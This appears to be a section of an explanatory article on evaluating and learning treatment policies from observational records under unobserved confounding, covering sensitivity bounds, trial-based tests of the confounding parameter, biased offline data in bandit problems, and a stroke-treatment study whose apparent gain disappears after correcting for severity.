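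Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) use the narrower kind of bound in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*. They call it sharp because no valid bound could be tighter under the same assumptions. For an upper bound with $\Gamma=2$ and a propensity of 0.5, the worst third of the recorded outcomes are weighted by 1.5 and the rest by 0.75. If the limit were 16%, the sharp bound would show that the treatment was acceptable, while the older bound would be inconclusive.

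The model gives a useful answer only if $\Gamma$ is large enough. In the courier shop, the interfering packer cut the odds that a fragile parcel went by the cheap courier by a factor of about 2.7. With $\Gamma$ set to that value and a recorded breakage rate of 4%, the range runs from about 1.8% to 10%, which includes the true rate of 8.5%. With $\Gamma=2$, the upper end would be 7.6%, so a shop with a limit of 8% would wrongly approve the courier.

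### Learning from the hormone records

Kallus and Zhou used the sensitivity model to choose a policy as well as to evaluate one. Their method starts from a baseline policy $\pi_0$, such as treating nobody, and looks for the policy that compares best with it in the worst case:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\;\max_{W\in\mathcal W_\Gamma}\big[\hat V_W(\pi)-\hat V_W(\pi_0)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal W_\Gamma$ is the set of weights that $\Gamma$ allows, and lower values are better. The baseline scores zero against itself, so the method keeps the baseline unless another policy does better under every allowed set of weights. Kallus and Zhou proved that, if $\Gamma$ is large enough, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of records grows.

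They tested this by learning policies from the observational study and evaluating them on the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, minus an assumed bonus for each treated woman to represent relief from symptoms. They tried bonuses from 0.5 to 1.5.

With a bonus of 0.93, policies from two ordinary methods did worse in the trial than treating nobody. The cautious method did better than treating nobody for some values of $\Gamma$, and in those cases it tended to treat younger women. With small bonuses, it avoided the harm that ordinary weighting caused but could not improve on treating nobody. With the largest bonuses, treatment was good for nearly everyone, and ordinary weighting did better because the cautious method treated too few women.

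This is good evidence that ignoring confounding can produce a harmful policy from real records. It's weaker evidence that the cautious method would have found the right treatment rule, because the bonus was invented and the outcome wasn't heart attacks. The trial data also showed which values of $\Gamma$ worked, which an analyst with only the records would not have known.

Hess and colleagues compared their sharper method with Kallus and Zhou's in simulations where they knew the true $\Gamma$. The table shows each policy's average outcome minus a random policy's, so lower numbers are better.

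| True Γ | Ordinary weighting | Kallus and Zhou | Sharp bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.31 | −1.21 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.60 | −0.70 | −1.00 |
| 8 | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.66 |
| 16 | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.30 |

Protection against confounding made the policy slightly worse when confounding was mild and much better when it was strong. Both cautious methods used the true $\Gamma$, which gave them an advantage.

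In a second test, Hess and colleagues introduced confounding into data from a randomised stroke trial by deleting certain patients based on their blood pressure and then removing the blood-pressure variable. Their method did best at $\Gamma=24$, but if the treatment groups were about equal in size, the deletions correspond to a $\Gamma$ of only about 2. The $\Gamma$ that gives the best policy can therefore differ greatly from the actual strength of the confounding.

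### Confounding at every step

These methods cover single decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) showed why sequences of decisions are much harder. Its $\Gamma$ differs slightly because it limits how far the odds of an action can differ between two patients with identical records.

In their example, an unrecorded coin toss determines each patient's outcome, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Treatment has no effect, so always choosing treatment A has a true value of 0.5. Doctors can see the coin, and with $\Gamma=1.5$ they choose A at each step about 55% of the time for heads patients and 45% for tails patients. Over $T$ steps, heads patients are therefore $\Gamma^{T/2}$ times as likely as tails patients to receive A every time. This factor is about 17 after 14 steps, roughly the average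 length of a stay in the AI Clinician's data. Even with unlimited records, importance weighting would then estimate the value of always choosing A at 0.94.

A bound that allows for such errors has to multiply them too. If each decision's weight can be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the product of 14 weights can be wrong by a factor of about 290, so hardly any policy could get a certificate.

Namkoong and colleagues therefore assume that unrecorded information directly affected only one decision, and that the analyst knows which. For example, an emergency doctor may delay antibiotics for sepsis because undiagnosed heart failure makes the case confusing. The team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. To find a lower bound, the researchers fit a regression at the confounded decision, penalising overestimates $\Gamma$ times as heavily as underestimates, which pulls the fitted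 values down.

They tested the method on a sepsis simulator with five decisions, comparing a policy that always starts with antibiotics with one that never does. The true $\Gamma$ was 5. The new bounds showed that starting with antibiotics was better for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6. A simpler bound, which multiplies or divides the weights by $\Gamma$, became inconclusive at 1.75.

In a simulation of speech therapy for autistic children, ordinary evaluation rated the worse of two policies higher. Under the new bound with $\Gamma=2$, confounding alone could explain the apparent advantage.

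The assumption that only one decision is confounded is plausible for the first dose of antibiotics, but much less plausible for fluids and vasopressors, which doctors adjust repeatedly. Namkoong and colleagues note that the test is still useful there as a minimum requirement, since a result that fails under one confounded decision will also fail under several. They found that poor overlap between policies became a problem beyond about ten steps, and they left the case of two to five confounded decisions to future research. For high-risk uses, they recommend a limited live evaluation even after a favourable result.

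Taufiq instead derived bounds for sequences. These bounds hold under any amount of confounding, and he used them to look for errors in a simulator of human physiology. Such bounds can prove that a prediction is wrong even when they are too wide to prove that a policy is safe.

### Who can justify a value of Γ

The records can't show how strongly an unrecorded cause affected treatment. Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the doctors who made the treatment decisions, since they may know what they noticed but didn't write down. In the hormone case, though, the women's own choices also affected who was treated, and their doctors may not have known about their diet and exercise.

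Kallus and Zhou suggest using the recorded variables to judge how strong unrecorded confounding might be. The analyst leaves out one variable at a time, sees how much the estimated odds of treatment change, and asks whether an unrecorded cause could matter as much. In the hormone data, leaving out most variables changed the odds by factors between about 0.8 and 1.2, although age mattered more. A policy trained with $\Gamma=1.14$ appeared safe for confounding up to 1.2 and gave up little benefit if the confounding was weaker. A policy trained with $\Gamma=1.05$ could do considerable harm if the confounding was between 1.1 and 1.2.

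De Bartolomeis and colleagues object that the true confounding can be arbitrarily far from a value chosen this way. They used the trial to estimate that $\Gamma$ for heart disease in the full observational data was at least 1.224, just above the range that Kallus and Zhou considered. The two teams prepared the data differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a value of 1.2 may well have been too low.

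An analyst can also report the *critical value*, the smallest $\Gamma$ at which the conclusion no longer holds. When the harm is rare and the question is whether a treatment reduces it, the bounds above imply that the critical value is the recorded rate without treatment divided by the recorded rate with it. A 40–50% lower rate of heart disease gives a critical value between about 1.7 and 2. Doctors can then discuss whether something unrecorded could have changed the odds of treatment that much, which is easier than agreeing on an exact value of $\Gamma$.

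### Testing an assumed Γ with a trial

A randomised trial can show that an assumed $\Gamma$ is too low. In the earlier example, with a recorded harm rate of 10%, $\Gamma=2$ implies a true rate of at most 15%. Suppose a trial gives the treatment to 100 similar patients and 25 are harmed. The 95% confidence interval, about 17% to 33%, is entirely above 15%, so $\Gamma$ must be at least 2.3.

If 10 of the 100 patients came to harm instead, every value of $\Gamma$ would fit, because raising $\Gamma$ only widens the range. That result would not show that $\Gamma=2$ is high enough. A trial can therefore give only a lower limit for $\Gamma$.

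De Bartolomeis and colleagues turned this idea into a formal test that allows for sampling error in both the trial and the records. They raise $\Gamma$ from 1 until the trial's result no longer contradicts the range from the records, which gives a lower limit on the strength of the confounding. If this limit is higher than the critical value, the confounding is strong enough to overturn the finding from the records.

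| Outcome and women included | Critical Γ | Lower limit from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, including past users | 1.164 | 1.224 |
| Heart disease, no previous users | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| Stroke, including past users | 1.172 | 1.207 |
| Stroke, no previous users | 1.017 | 1.052 |

The test flags the heart-disease finding only when the data include past users, which supports the timing explanation. It flags both stroke findings, where other unrecorded causes may remain. But the second row doesn't show that the records are reliable for new users, because its critical value of 1.017 means that changing the odds of treatment by less than 2% could overturn the finding. The first critical value is also far below 1.7, which suggests that the apparent protection was much smaller in this version of the data than the 40–50% in Kallus and Zhou's summary.

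The test assumes that the therapy has the same effect in both studies for women with the same recorded characteristics. If the effects differ, the difference can look like confounding. The test also can't detect errors that cancel out on average, or confounding among kinds of people the trial did not include. The second limitation is serious if researchers restrict the trial to low-risk patients to keep it safe.

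### Biased records and live experiments

Records might still help someone who is willing to experiment but wants to do as little of it as possible. In a *bandit* problem, a program repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results. A standard method, UCB, chooses the option with the highest upper confidence bound, so it keeps trying an option until the results show that another is better. If old records are accurate, they could replace some of those trials.

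Cheung and Lyu (2024) proved in *Leveraging (Biased) Information* that this saving always carries a risk. Without a known limit on the bias, no method can improve on UCB when the records are right and also match it when they are wrong, even with unlimited records. Suppose option 1 looks slightly better than option 2 in the records. The same records could arise whether option 1 or option 2 is actually better. To gain from the records in the first case, a program must try option 2 less often than UCB would. It then collects too little evidence to detect the second case, and does worse there than if it had ignored the records.

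A known limit gets around this result. Let $V$ be the most that an option's average in the records can differ from its present average. For an option with $n$ live trials and $m$ records, Cheung and Lyu calculate two upper bounds:

$$\bar R+\sqrt{\frac{2L}{n}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{n\bar R+m\bar X}{n+m}+\sqrt{\frac{2L}{n+m}}+\frac{m}{n+m}V.$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average of the live results, $\bar X$ is the average in the records, and $L$ is a logarithmic term that sets the confidence level. The method uses the lower of the two bounds. With 100 live trials, 10,000 records and $L=10$, the margin in the first bound is 0.45. If $V$ is 0.05, the two margins in the second bound total 0.09, so the records help a great deal. If $V$ is 0.5, they total 0.54, and the method does not use the records unless their average is clearly lower than the live one.

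Like $\Gamma$, $V$ has to come from outside knowledge. Cheung and Lyu note that their result also implies that an algorithm can't learn $V$ from the live results and still beat UCB. Bias in the records can help, as in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025), where some simulated records exaggerate the best option's lead and so make it easier to find. But a user with no other information can't tell helpful bias from misleading bias.

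### A stroke study that passed a standard check

The stroke study mentioned in the sepsis case, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, shows how an apparent improvement can pass a common test for confounding and still disappear. The study was published in August 2026 and covered 44,894 patients from 20 South Korean hospitals. Its program chose among six combinations of anti-clotting drugs and statins, and the study used fitted Q-evaluation to compare the program's policy with the doctors' choices.

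The main reward came from a disability scale that runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), measured three months after the stroke. With a reward typical of such research, the program's policy appeared to outperform the doctors' by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the apparent gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

The study then calculated an E-value, which, as in the vasopressin study, is the strength an unrecorded cause would need to explain the whole finding. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1, the formula is

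$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

For a ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its reciprocal. If hormone users had 40–50% less heart disease, the E-value would be between 2.7 and 3.4. The trial contradicted the finding, even though E-values of that size may seem reassuring. An E-value doesn't show whether an unmeasured common cause that strong exists, and it doesn't account for errors in timing.

The gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which looks extremely robust but depends on the precision of the estimate as well as on the size of the gain. An E-value requires a risk ratio, so the study converted the difference in average reward into one by raising $e$ to the power of the gain divided by its standard error. Halving the standard error would raise the E-value from 18 to about 178, even though an unrecorded cause could explain the same gain just as easily. The study calls the conversion non-standard.

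The gain was also tiny. One point on the disability scale is worth 0.167 in reward, so 0.0101 is about 0.06 of a point.

The researchers suspected that the reward mostly reflected how ill patients had been on arrival. To correct for this, they used a second program to predict each patient's disability from information recorded before treatment. Subtracting the prediction left a reward for doing better than expected. They applied the same correction to the penalty for early deterioration.

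| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Typical reward | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| With penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Severity removed from final disability only | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Severity removed from both | 0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |

With both corrections, the gain was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.291). In a similar analysis of disability after one year, the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. According to the study, an E-value can't detect this problem, termed "reward-embedded confounding", because an E-value concerns unrecorded causes and the hospitals had recorded severity.

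This explanation is only partly convincing. Both policies start with the same patients, so subtracting a prediction based only on their initial condition should not change the true difference between the policies. The large change in the estimate suggests that fitted Q-evaluation had not properly adjusted for severity. The corrected reward also left out a separate penalty for death and a bonus for a very good recovery. Correcting the final disability score raised the effective sample size from 0.21% to 2.5% of the patients, which suggests that the learned policy changed too. In the third row, a partial correction turned the gain into a loss, which is further evidence that the estimates depend heavily on how the researcher defines the reward.

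The p-values probably overstate the evidence, since each comes from 15 evaluations that reused the same patients. The study itself reports several limits. The correction could have removed up to 27% of a real treatment effect. About 98% of the recorded features were the same at both decision points, and the one clinical measurement that could change was missing for about 80% of patients. The hospitals were specialist centres that already followed treatment guidelines closely, so there may have been little left to improve. The study could reliably detect only gains of about 0.006 to 0.010 or more, depending on the reward, so a smaller benefit remains possible.
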